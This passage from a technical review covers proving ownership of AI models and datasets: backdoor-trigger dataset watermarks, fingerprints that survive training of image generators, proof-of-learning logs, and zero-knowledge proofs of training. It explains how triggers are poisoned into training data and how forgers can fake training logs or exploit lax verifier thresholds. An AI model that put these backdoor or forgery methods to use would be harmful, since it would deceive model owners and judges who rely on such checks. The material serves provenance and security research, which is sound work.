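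It still checks an answer the owner already knows. A token that ranks fifteenth confirms the answer, but someone who didn't already know it couldn't have read it from the model.

The test also favoured the owner in some ways. The owner knew the rival's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and model design, and the largest model had 1.4 billion parameters. The marked passages appeared more than once in the data, but many trainers remove duplicates. Marking 0.005% of a dataset takes 500,000 tokens if the dataset has ten billion, but 500 million if it has ten trillion, which few owners could supply. The rival's service must also return its 20 most likely tokens.

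### Two target classes instead of one

Backdoor watermarks usually tie a trigger to one class, and software that cleans training data looks for that pattern. *Unshaken by Weak Embedding* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) presents DIP, which ties a trigger to several classes in preset proportions. DIP is meant for people who sell data to a broker and suspect that the broker resells it without paying them.

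The contributor picks 1% of its examples, using a clustering method to make them varied and typical of the whole, and adds a trigger to each. It then labels 20% of them as one class and 80% as another. To check a model, it submits 100 new examples with the trigger and runs two tests, one for whether the answers fall in the two classes and one for whether they do so in the ratio 2:8. If the service returns probabilities, the contributor can use a less noticeable version, adding three correctly labelled copies of each marked example so that the model keeps giving the right answer but assigns about a quarter of the probability to the target class.

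On three image datasets, the model gave one of the target classes for 88.3% of triggered pictures on average, while the quieter version worked on 94.6%. Test accuracy fell by no more than 0.6 points. For text, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write "NDSS" or "SSDN" after a trigger, and it did so 90.3% of the time.

The statistical evidence is weaker than those success rates suggest. For text, the test of the answers failed every time, and the test of the ratio gave *p*-values between about 10<sup>−2</sup> and 10<sup>−4</sup>. Wang and colleagues accept a claim if either *p*-value is below 0.05, which could nearly double the false-positive rate of a single test. In their own checks, wrong triggers and unmarked models gave values close to 1, so false alarms may be rare when claimants are honest. A dishonest claimant could try many triggers to find one that passes, and the forged dataset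 triggers discussed earlier would be a threat here too.

DIP also carries little information about who the owner is. With ten classes, there are 90 ways to choose a common target and a rare one, so the choice can encode less than seven bits.

Both methods use labels or preset words, but many large image models learn from unlabeled pictures. In contrastive learning, a model learns to produce similar representations for two altered versions of the same picture. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, examined six backdoor attacks on such models and found that four could serve as dataset watermarks. The model's representations of pictures containing the trigger cluster tightly, even when the attack mostly fails. The owner measures that clustering, which again shows only that a mark is present.

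### The longest message read back through training

Image generators offer a more direct route because their output can carry a message. In *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models*, Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020) used a neural network to hide the same 100 bits in every training picture, then trained several generators from scratch. A decoder correctly read between 93% and 99% of the bits from the generators' pictures. When the bits were hidden with two conventional techniques instead, the decoder got 51% and 53% right, about what guessing gives.

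The longest payload read back so far seems to be 128 bits, in *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models* (2023). Every CIFAR-10 image carried the payload, and a decoder recovered 90.3% of the bits from the output of a diffusion model, which turns random noise into images step by step.

| Work | Payload | Training | Bits read correctly | Chance of an accidental match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 100 bits | From scratch | 93–99% | 2<sup>−66</sup> to 2<sup>−93</sup> |
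| *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models* | 128 bits | On the marked dataset | 90.3% | About 2<sup>−70</sup> |

Neither result reaches 2<sup>−128</sup>. If the judge fixes the decoder in advance and requires the payload to be a hash of the claimant's name and some random digits, a forger can still try different digits until the hash is close enough to the fixed string read from the model. At 2<sup>−70</sup> that takes about 10<sup>21</sup> hashes, which is more than a lone forger could compute but about what all the world's Bitcoin miners compute in a few seconds. The owner may be able to reduce the bit errors by generating many pictures and taking a majority vote on each bit. This would fix errors that vary from picture to picture, but not bits that the model learned wrongly, and an average accuracy does not distinguish between the two.

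Both experiments also marked every picture used to train the model. A dataset owner can rarely do that, because developers usually combine data from many sources. *Hey That's Mine Imperceptible Watermarks are Preserved in Diffusion Generated Outputs* (2023) marked a fifth of one CIFAR-10 class, or 2% of the dataset, and found that the mark carried over less well when the training data also included many similar unmarked pictures.

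The results are much worse for developers who start from an existing model. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on small datasets in which every picture was marked, and tried five multi-bit methods. The average share of correct bits ranged from 50.13% to 62.00%. Yu and colleagues' method, which DWBench calls ArtiGAN, scored 54.03%. DWBench counts a picture as marked if more than 55% of its bits match, but a random 100-bit string would pass that test about 14% of the time.

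Li, Ding and colleagues (2025) had more success with a much shorter message in *HMARK*. They change a picture's content very slightly, for instance by making a face look a little older or altering its make-up, because a generator learns content more readily than pixel noise. After fine-tuning a face generator on 10,000 marked pictures, they read 95.07% of the bits of an 8-bit message from the generated pictures alone, without access to the model. But a perfect 8-bit match happens by chance once in 256 tries, which is far too often to prove ownership.

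Nobody seems to have published a method that reads a multi-bit payload from a language model trained on marked text. In their 2025 survey, Li and colleagues noted that most work on protecting datasets concerned images and that text had received little attention.

### Several marks and several owners

Several parties often handle the same dataset, and a developer may combine data from many owners. Ren and colleagues tested what happens when more than one party adds a watermark.

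When successive distributors marked the same pictures, a later mark sometimes erased an earlier one. Two backdoor methods normally flagged about 90% of test inputs, but only 7.2% and 5.9% once the pictures also carried a later mark from a third method, SleepAgent. In other cases, one mark triggered the test for another. A method that hides its signal in a picture's frequencies scored 81.4% on its own, but 100% at the same marking rate whenever the dataset also carried a mark called EnTruth, regardless of which mark came first.

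Adding owners caused a more serious problem. Ren and colleagues gave one, two or five owners each their own version of the same method and trained a model on all their data. They then ran the test for another owner whose data they had not used. The table shows how often test inputs triggered a detection, with the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate.

| Method | One owner: its own test | One owner: uninvolved person's test | Five owners: their own tests | Five owners: uninvolved person's test |
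|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVBW (a pattern tied to one class) | 90.5% | 7.5% | 92.8% | 2.8% |
| UBWP (a pattern that scatters the answers) | 84.0% | 6.9% | 87.5% | 84.7% |
| DiagnoB (slight warping, with a trigger in the caption) | 98.0% | 0.7% | 98.5% | 14.7% |
| EnTruth (trigger words that call up a set picture) | 94.0% | 6.7% | 59.6% | 54.7% |

With five owners, UBWP and EnTruth could hardly distinguish people whose data the developer used from people whose data it did not. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model learns what the triggers have in common, so it responds to any similar trigger. Multi-bit marks instead became harder to read, with the best of the five methods in this test recovering 58.3% of the bits with one owner and 49.6% with five.

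Random answers avoid these false accusations in principle. The data-taggant formula depends only on the uninvolved owner's random draw, so it holds no matter how many other people marked the data. The formula does not establish whether a model can learn the keys of many owners at once, and DWBench does not include data taggants.

### What marking costs the owner

The share of data that must be marked varies widely. In DWBench's tests on CIFAR-10, all ten classifier methods worked when 10% of the images were marked, nine worked reliably at 1%, and only three did at 0.1%, or 50 images. DVBW and one other method worked every time with five marked images. For image generators, eight of ten single-bit methods worked when half the images were marked, and none did at 2%. Data taggants failed when the marked share of ImageNet fell from 0.1% to 0.01%.

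Heavy marking can make the dataset worse for honest licensees as well as thieves. At a 10% marking rate, five of the ten classifier methods reduced accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points, because they spoiled most of the pictures in one class. At 1%, no method reduced accuracy by more than 0.8 points.

The trainer may also filter out the marked examples. Bouaziz and colleagues tried three programs that look for poisoned training data, and none found the taggants much more often than guessing would. A clustering program did worse than guessing, because it searches for isolated pictures and the taggants were close together. Their closeness is also a weakness, since a patient trainer could inspect whole clusters by eye. The marks that generators learn most readily are often the easiest to see. EnTruth's pictures had a PSNR of 9.59, well below the minimum of 22 that Ren and colleagues required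 of other methods.

The most lasting drawback is that the owner can mark a dataset only once. After release, the lab cannot mark the copies people already have, and anyone who compares an old copy with a newly marked one can see which examples changed. The lab also cannot replace a key it had to reveal in a dispute, or strengthen a mark that a new training method weakens. A publisher that adds material every day can at least mark the new material. For a finished dataset, the lab has to choose its keys, and commit to enough of them for several disputes, before the first download.

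## Can a trainer prove how a model was trained, and at what cost?

A lab that trained its own model has records that a thief doesn't get by copying the finished weights: the partly trained versions, the order in which the model saw the data, and the random numbers that the software drew during training. The lab could offer these records as evidence, with or without a watermark. Keeping them doesn't change the model, so it doesn't reduce accuracy.

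*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a procedure. Its name comes from proof-of-work, in which a computer shows that it has done a large amount of computation, as Bitcoin miners do.

### Replaying a log

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the software takes a small batch of examples and computes the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each weight. It then moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

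*W<sub>i</sub>* = *W*<sub>*i*−1</sub> − *η*∇*L*,

where *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the move.

Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, each training example is a number *y*, the loss is (*w* − *y*)<sup>2</sup> and the learning rate is ¼. The gradient is 2(*w* − *y*), so each step moves *w* halfway towards the example. If *w* starts at 0 and the examples are 4 and then 6, *w* becomes 2 and then 4.

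In proof-of-learning, the lab logs its weights every *k* steps, along with the examples in each batch, a signature of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The judge loads one set of logged weights, repeats the next *k* steps with the same batches, and compares the result with the next logged weights. In the example, the judge would load the weight 2, train on the training example 6, and get 4, which matches the log.

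On real hardware, the recomputed weights never match the logged weights exactly, because graphics processors introduce small rounding differences. The judge therefore accepts a stretch of the log if the distance between the two sets of weights is below a threshold *δ*. Jia and colleagues set *δ* above the usual reproduction error and far below the distance between the final weights of two complete runs with different random choices.

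The log must begin with random weights or with a model that has a valid log of its own. Otherwise, a thief could declare the stolen weights as the starting point and log a few genuine steps from there.

One copy of a model with eight billion weights takes 16 GB at two bytes per weight, so a log of a thousand copies takes 16 TB. The lab may also have to save the running averages that many training methods use. Replaying a tenth of a $100 million training run would cost about $10 million.

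Jia and colleagues therefore let the judge check only some of the steps, starting with the largest updates in each pass through the data. A forger might train honestly from random weights for a while and then jump to the stolen ones. If that leaves one false stretch among a thousand, ten random checks have a 1% chance of finding it. But the jump is a large update, so a judge who checks the largest updates first will catch it.

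Jia and colleagues also considered a thief who has the finished weights, the architecture and the training data, but not the random choices, and who tries to run the training backwards. This is easy for the one-weight model, where the previous weight is 2 × 4 − 6 = 2. In a deep network, the gradient depends in a complicated way on the earlier weights, which the thief doesn't know. The thief has to search for them, computing another gradient for each guess. Jia and colleagues concluded that going backwards takes at least as much computation as training.

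### Forging a log

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes how a thief can exploit the threshold, which is easier than running the training backwards. The thief picks a starting point, draws a straight line from there to the stolen weights, and places false checkpoints along it less than *δ* apart. The thief then alters the training examples until their gradient is almost zero. When the judge repeats the training from one checkpoint, the weights barely move, so they are still within *δ* of the next. If *δ* is a tenth of the length of the line, eleven equal steps are enough.

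*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that the attack needs a lenient verifier. The attack's test on CIFAR-100 let the weights drift by 10% over 100 steps, and the attack stopped working when Fang and colleagues made both numbers ten times smaller. They also could not make the 2021 paper's other idea work, altering a batch until one step leads straight to the stolen weights. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, while an update to even a small network, ResNet-20, has 270,000, so changing pictures can produce only a tiny share of the possible updates.

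But Fang and colleagues, who included all seven designers of proof-of-learning, built attacks that worked for every configuration they tried and took much less computation. One weakness they exploited was that the judge checks the largest updates. A forger who knows this can make a few genuine updates larger than all the false ones, so that the judge checks only the genuine ones.

A judge could make this trick harder by checking some random stretches as well as the largest updates. That doesn't solve the problem with the threshold, since every stretch of a carefully spaced false log passes. Setting a tighter threshold safely requires knowing how rounding noise builds up during training, and Fang and colleagues found no theory that predicts it. They also couldn't rule out that someone holding the final weights could find a valid path to them without a lot of computation, though they knew of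 no practical attack that does this. They concluded that nobody can design a provably secure check without a better understanding of how deep networks learn.

Even a log that passes may not identify the data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) builds on the finding that a trainer can replace examples from one dataset with examples from another and get almost identical updates, because each step uses only the batch's average gradient. In the one-weight model, a batch containing 4 and 8 has the same effect as a batch containing 6 and 6. So if the lab accuses the rival of training on the lab's dataset, the rival could search for examples from outside it that give nearly the same updates and put those in the log.

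### Where proof-of-learning stands

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed both problems as unsolved: making the method efficient enough for large models and making it resist attack. *Training-Verifiable and Ownership-Protected Neural Networks* (Deng, 2026) addresses the first with a method called PoLO, which divides training into segments and embeds a watermark in each. The watermarks are linked in a chain, so the judge can read them instead of repeating training steps. Checking took 1.5% to 10% as much computation as with earlier methods, and the judge doesn't need the training data. But reading the watermarks gives weaker evidence than repeating the steps, because it shows only that someone embedded a chain of watermarks, not that each training step was correct.

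If the lab timestamped its checkpoints during training, most forgeries don't matter, because a log forged after the release will have a later date. How much work forgery takes then matters mainly when the forger had the weights before release. Fang and colleagues also recommend commitments, particularly to the dataset.

### From a log to a zero-knowledge proof

A judge who replays a training log sees the lab's weights and data, but a zero-knowledge proof of training lets the lab keep both secret. The lab publishes commitments to its dataset, starting weights and final weights, and proves that running a stated algorithm on the committed dataset and starting weights produces the final weights.

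As with proofs that a model contains a watermark, the lab rewrites the computation as equations. In the one-weight model, each step satisfies

2*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w*<sub>old</sub> + *y*.

To prove the two steps above, the lab shows that it knows numbers that match its commitments and satisfy 2 × 2 = 0 + 4 and 2 × 4 = 2 + 6. The judge learns none of the numbers. For a real network, the equations have to cover the calculation of the model's answers, the gradient of every trainable weight, and the update. The lab needs a new set of equations for every step.

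These equations use whole numbers, while most labs train with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. A lab therefore can't simply take a model it finished last year and prove its exact history. It has to train in the proof's arithmetic from the start, or accept a proof that allows small differences, which again gives a forger some room to cheat.

The time needed to prove a training step depends on the model and on how many of its weights the step changes. According to the comparison in *zkLLMPoT*, Kaizen, a 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, takes 882 seconds to prove one step for an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. ZKAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, takes 328 seconds for one with 3.5 million. A 2023 system handled only logistic regression, a much simpler model. For a model with about a thousand weights, it took ten minutes to make the proof and another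 hour to commit to the weights.

Language models have thousands of times as many weights, so researchers have started with fine-tuning that changes only a small adapter. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it consists of two thin matrices with 65,536 weights in total, or 256 times fewer. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report 16.8 seconds per step for a rank-8 adapter and 31.2 seconds for rank 16, with inputs of 2,048 tokens, in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured another system, VeriLoRA, on models with 7 and 13 billion weights in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*.

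The totals below assume 10,000 steps, proved one after another on the same equipment.

| System | What it trains | Proof per step | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Classifier, 10.1 million weights | 882 s | 102 days |
| ZKAudit | Classifier, 3.5 million weights | 328 s | 38 days |
| Akgül and colleagues | Rank-8 adapter | 16.8 s | 47 hours |
| Akgül and colleagues | Rank-16 adapter | 31.2 s | 87 hours |
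| VeriLoRA | Adapter for a model with 7 billion weights | 253 s | 29 days |
| VeriLoRA | Adapter for a model with 13 billion weights | 327 s | 38 days |

The systems ran on different hardware with different batches, so the table is not a ranking. The lowest figure is the hardest to interpret. Akgül and colleagues used two to four graphics processors, while Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on one, but that explains at most a factor of four in a fifteenfold difference. The size of the underlying model could explain the rest, but Xia and colleagues list it as not reported.

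If the reported proving time per step is right, proving a modest fine-tuning run is practical. One of Akgül and colleagues' datasets has 200,000 instruction-answer pairs. A single pass through it in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, which would take less than 15 hours to prove. Each step's proof includes hashes of the weights before and after the step, so the proofs form a chain. The researchers merge the proofs in pairs, and four graphics processors merged 10,000 of them in 8.7 minutes. The judge receives a single 4.1 MB proof that takes about 0.2 seconds to check.

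The lab commits to the dataset with a tree of hashes that includes the source and licence of each example. The proof can show that every batch came from that dataset and that, for example, no more than a fixed share was medical text. It also prevents the lab from changing the source and licence labels later, but it doesn't show that they were true, because the lab fills them in itself.

### Where the time and memory go

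VeriLoRA estimates that proving a training step takes about a thousand times as long as computing it, and Xia and colleagues measured a factor of 11,100 for the model with 7 billion weights. Even at the lower ratio, proving a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $100 billion. Training a whole model also involves far more equations than training an adapter.

This is partly because graphics processors are fast at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits, which take many instructions to multiply. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one adapter step on a model with 7 billion weights, these values and the related tables fill about 2.9 TB over the course of the proof. They fit on an 80 GB processor only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

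Xia and colleagues divided VeriLoRA's proving time by type of work. With inputs of 64 tokens, the largest share (47% for the smaller model) went to opening commitments, which shows that values used in the proof match the data the prover committed to earlier. With 2,048 tokens, that share fell to 26%. Opening the commitments to the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds at any input length. The time to open commitments to intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. Between 27% and 39% of the proving time went to lookups, which handle functions that don't reduce to addition and multiplication by checking each result against a table.

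Too little memory can also prevent a proof from running. The adapter step for the 13-billion-weight model needed at least 45 GB with 2,048 tokens, so it couldn't run on a 40 GB processor. Moving data between devices took at most 8% of the time in the cases the researchers could measure.

A judge would need more than four and a half days to check 10,000 VeriLoRA steps separately on the model with 7 billion weights, at the measured 39.7 seconds per step. Akgül and colleagues avoid this work by merging the proofs.

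Better software or hardware may make these proofs faster, but early results are mixed. Xia and colleagues made four improvements to zkLLM, a system that proves a language model produced a given answer, but proving time fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds because some improvements cancelled out others. They also reviewed twenty hardware designs for faster proofs, only three of which had been tried on a machine-learning model or circuit, in each case an image classifier.

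Their tests also showed that the modified version of zkLLM rejected shortened inputs and corrupted intermediate values but still accepted the proof when someone changed only the weights.

A trainer can reduce the computation by making commitments during training and later proving only a few of the steps. At Kaizen's rate, proving 100 randomly chosen steps takes about a day. If 5% of the steps are false, the sample misses all of them 0.6% of the time, but if a single step is false, it misses it 99% of the time. Xia and colleagues describe a system that stores commitments during fine-tuning and later repeats random parts of it in trusted hardware, a processor that certifies which program it ran. The system slowed training by 11% to 36%, and for a model with 14 billion weights it stored 179 to 304 GB for every 2,048 examples. A run on 200,000 examples would need about 17 to 30 TB. The judge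 also has to trust the maker of the processor.

### Proving a score instead of a history

*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, avoids the computation needed to prove each training step by proving the finished model's score on a measure such as loss. The auditor, who acts as the judge, chooses the measure. The trainer commits to the finished weights before the auditor picks the test sequences, so the trainer can't tune the model to them. The trainer then runs the model once on those sequences and proves the score. The computation needed doesn't depend on how long the model trained.

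Proving takes a reported 41 to 59 seconds with 512 tokens for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second. The trainer must also commit to the weights once per release, which takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or about half an hour for the largest model.

These times are estimates. The researchers timed individual operations on synthetic inputs, estimated some times from curves fitted to measurements at other sizes, and added everything up for each model's published dimensions. They did not prove a score for a real model from start to finish. They timed the operations on a processor that nobody else was using, and saw slowdowns of up to 70 times when the processor was shared.

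The larger problem for an ownership claim is that a thief can make the same proof, because it contains no training step despite being called a proof of training. Stolen weights get the same score as the original, and fine-tuning them may improve it. *zkLLMPoT* can also show that the committed model improves on an earlier committed version, but a thief could damage a copy of the stolen model and present that as the earlier version.

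The method could still help the judge test the rival's model. Suppose the lab had put a secret random number in each of its published documents, as in Zhang and colleagues' example of the news publisher. After the rival committed to its weights, the judge could ask for proven losses on a document with the real number and on 999 copies, each with a different random number. If the real number had no effect on training, the document containing it would have the lowest loss by chance once in a thousand tries. The rival could keep its weights secret, but it would have to take part, and the judge would still need evidence that the committed model is the one behind the chatbot.

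### Tying an answer to a certified dataset

In some disputes the question is whether a model learned from approved data. A hospital, for example, may want its staff to use only a model that the provider fine-tuned on the hospital's own records. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, propose attaching a proof to each answer. It works as follows:

1. The hospital hashes its dataset and signs a certificate containing the hash and a description of the data.
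2. The provider fine-tunes a base model and commits to the certificate and to the change in each layer's weights, Δ*W*.
3. It derives a list of random-looking numbers *v* from secret values it used in the commitments, multiplies Δ*W* by *v* entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a single number *B* per layer.
4. For each question, it proves that the hospital signed the certificate, that Δ*W* is the difference between the two models, and that it computed *B* correctly. It also includes a hash of the question and answer so that nobody can reuse the proof for another question.

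These steps don't connect Δ*W* to the data. Suppose the weight changes in a layer are (1, −2, 3) and *v* is (2, 1, 1), so *B* is 3. A provider that trained on other data and got the changes (4, 0, −1) would compute *B* = 7, and would need only the hospital's certificate to make an equally valid proof. The proof also doesn't show that the model produced the answer, because the answer enters only as part of a hash.

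Namazi and colleagues write that a valid proof implies that the authorised dataset influenced the model. But their formal definition of soundness counts a provider as cheating only if the hospital never signed its certificate, so a provider that holds a genuine certificate and ignores the dataset does not violate the definition.

ZKPROV proofs are fast to make because they leave out the training steps. The ZKPROV paper reports that a laptop made the proof for Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on 800 medical questions, in 0.8 to 1.5 seconds. Its comparison with other systems gives the proving time as 122 seconds and doesn't explain the difference. Either time is short next to that of a proof that covers training. A judge can conclude from a ZKPROV proof that the provider had the hospital's certificate for a dataset. This may help a company show that it had permission to use the data, but it doesn't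 show that the company used that data, or that it used no other data.

### What a training proof adds to an ownership claim

If the lab can prove every step from random weights to its released model, and it dated its commitments during training, its account of the training is very hard to dispute. A rival who claims to be the original author would need an equally complete history with earlier dates. The lab could get most of this benefit without zero-knowledge by giving its training log to a neutral expert. A zero-knowledge proof is worth the extra computation mainly when the lab can't let anyone see its data.

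But a thief can also produce a valid proof of training. It can collect a million answers from the lab's chatbot, commit to them as its dataset, and correctly train a new model on them from random weights. The proof is valid because it covers only the files and the algorithm, not how the trainer obtained the files. If the data stays secret, the judge can't tell that the lab's model wrote it. To detect the copying, someone has to inspect the dataset, or the lab has to look for its own watermarks in the new model.

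The judge also has to check the starting weights, as with a replayed log. Akgül and colleagues' proof starts from a public model, which is reasonable for fine-tuning. But a thief could start from the stolen model, train a small adapter for it and prove each step of that training.

Training records may be most useful to an innocent developer who faces a false claim. A developer with dated checkpoints going back to random weights can show that it didn't copy a dishonest claimant's weights, even if its model happens to give the "wrong" answers that the claimant registered in advance. The records are less helpful against an accusation about data, because the developer may have substituted examples in them or trained other, undisclosed models.

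None of this lets the lab show that an uncooperative rival copied its model. The lab's proof covers only its own weights, and proving how the rival's weights were trained requires records that only the rival has. To connect the two models, the lab still needs a watermark, a fingerprint or a direct comparison of the weights. The judge also can't treat a missing proof as a sign of guilt, because at these costs even an honest developer couldn't prove the full training history of a large language model.
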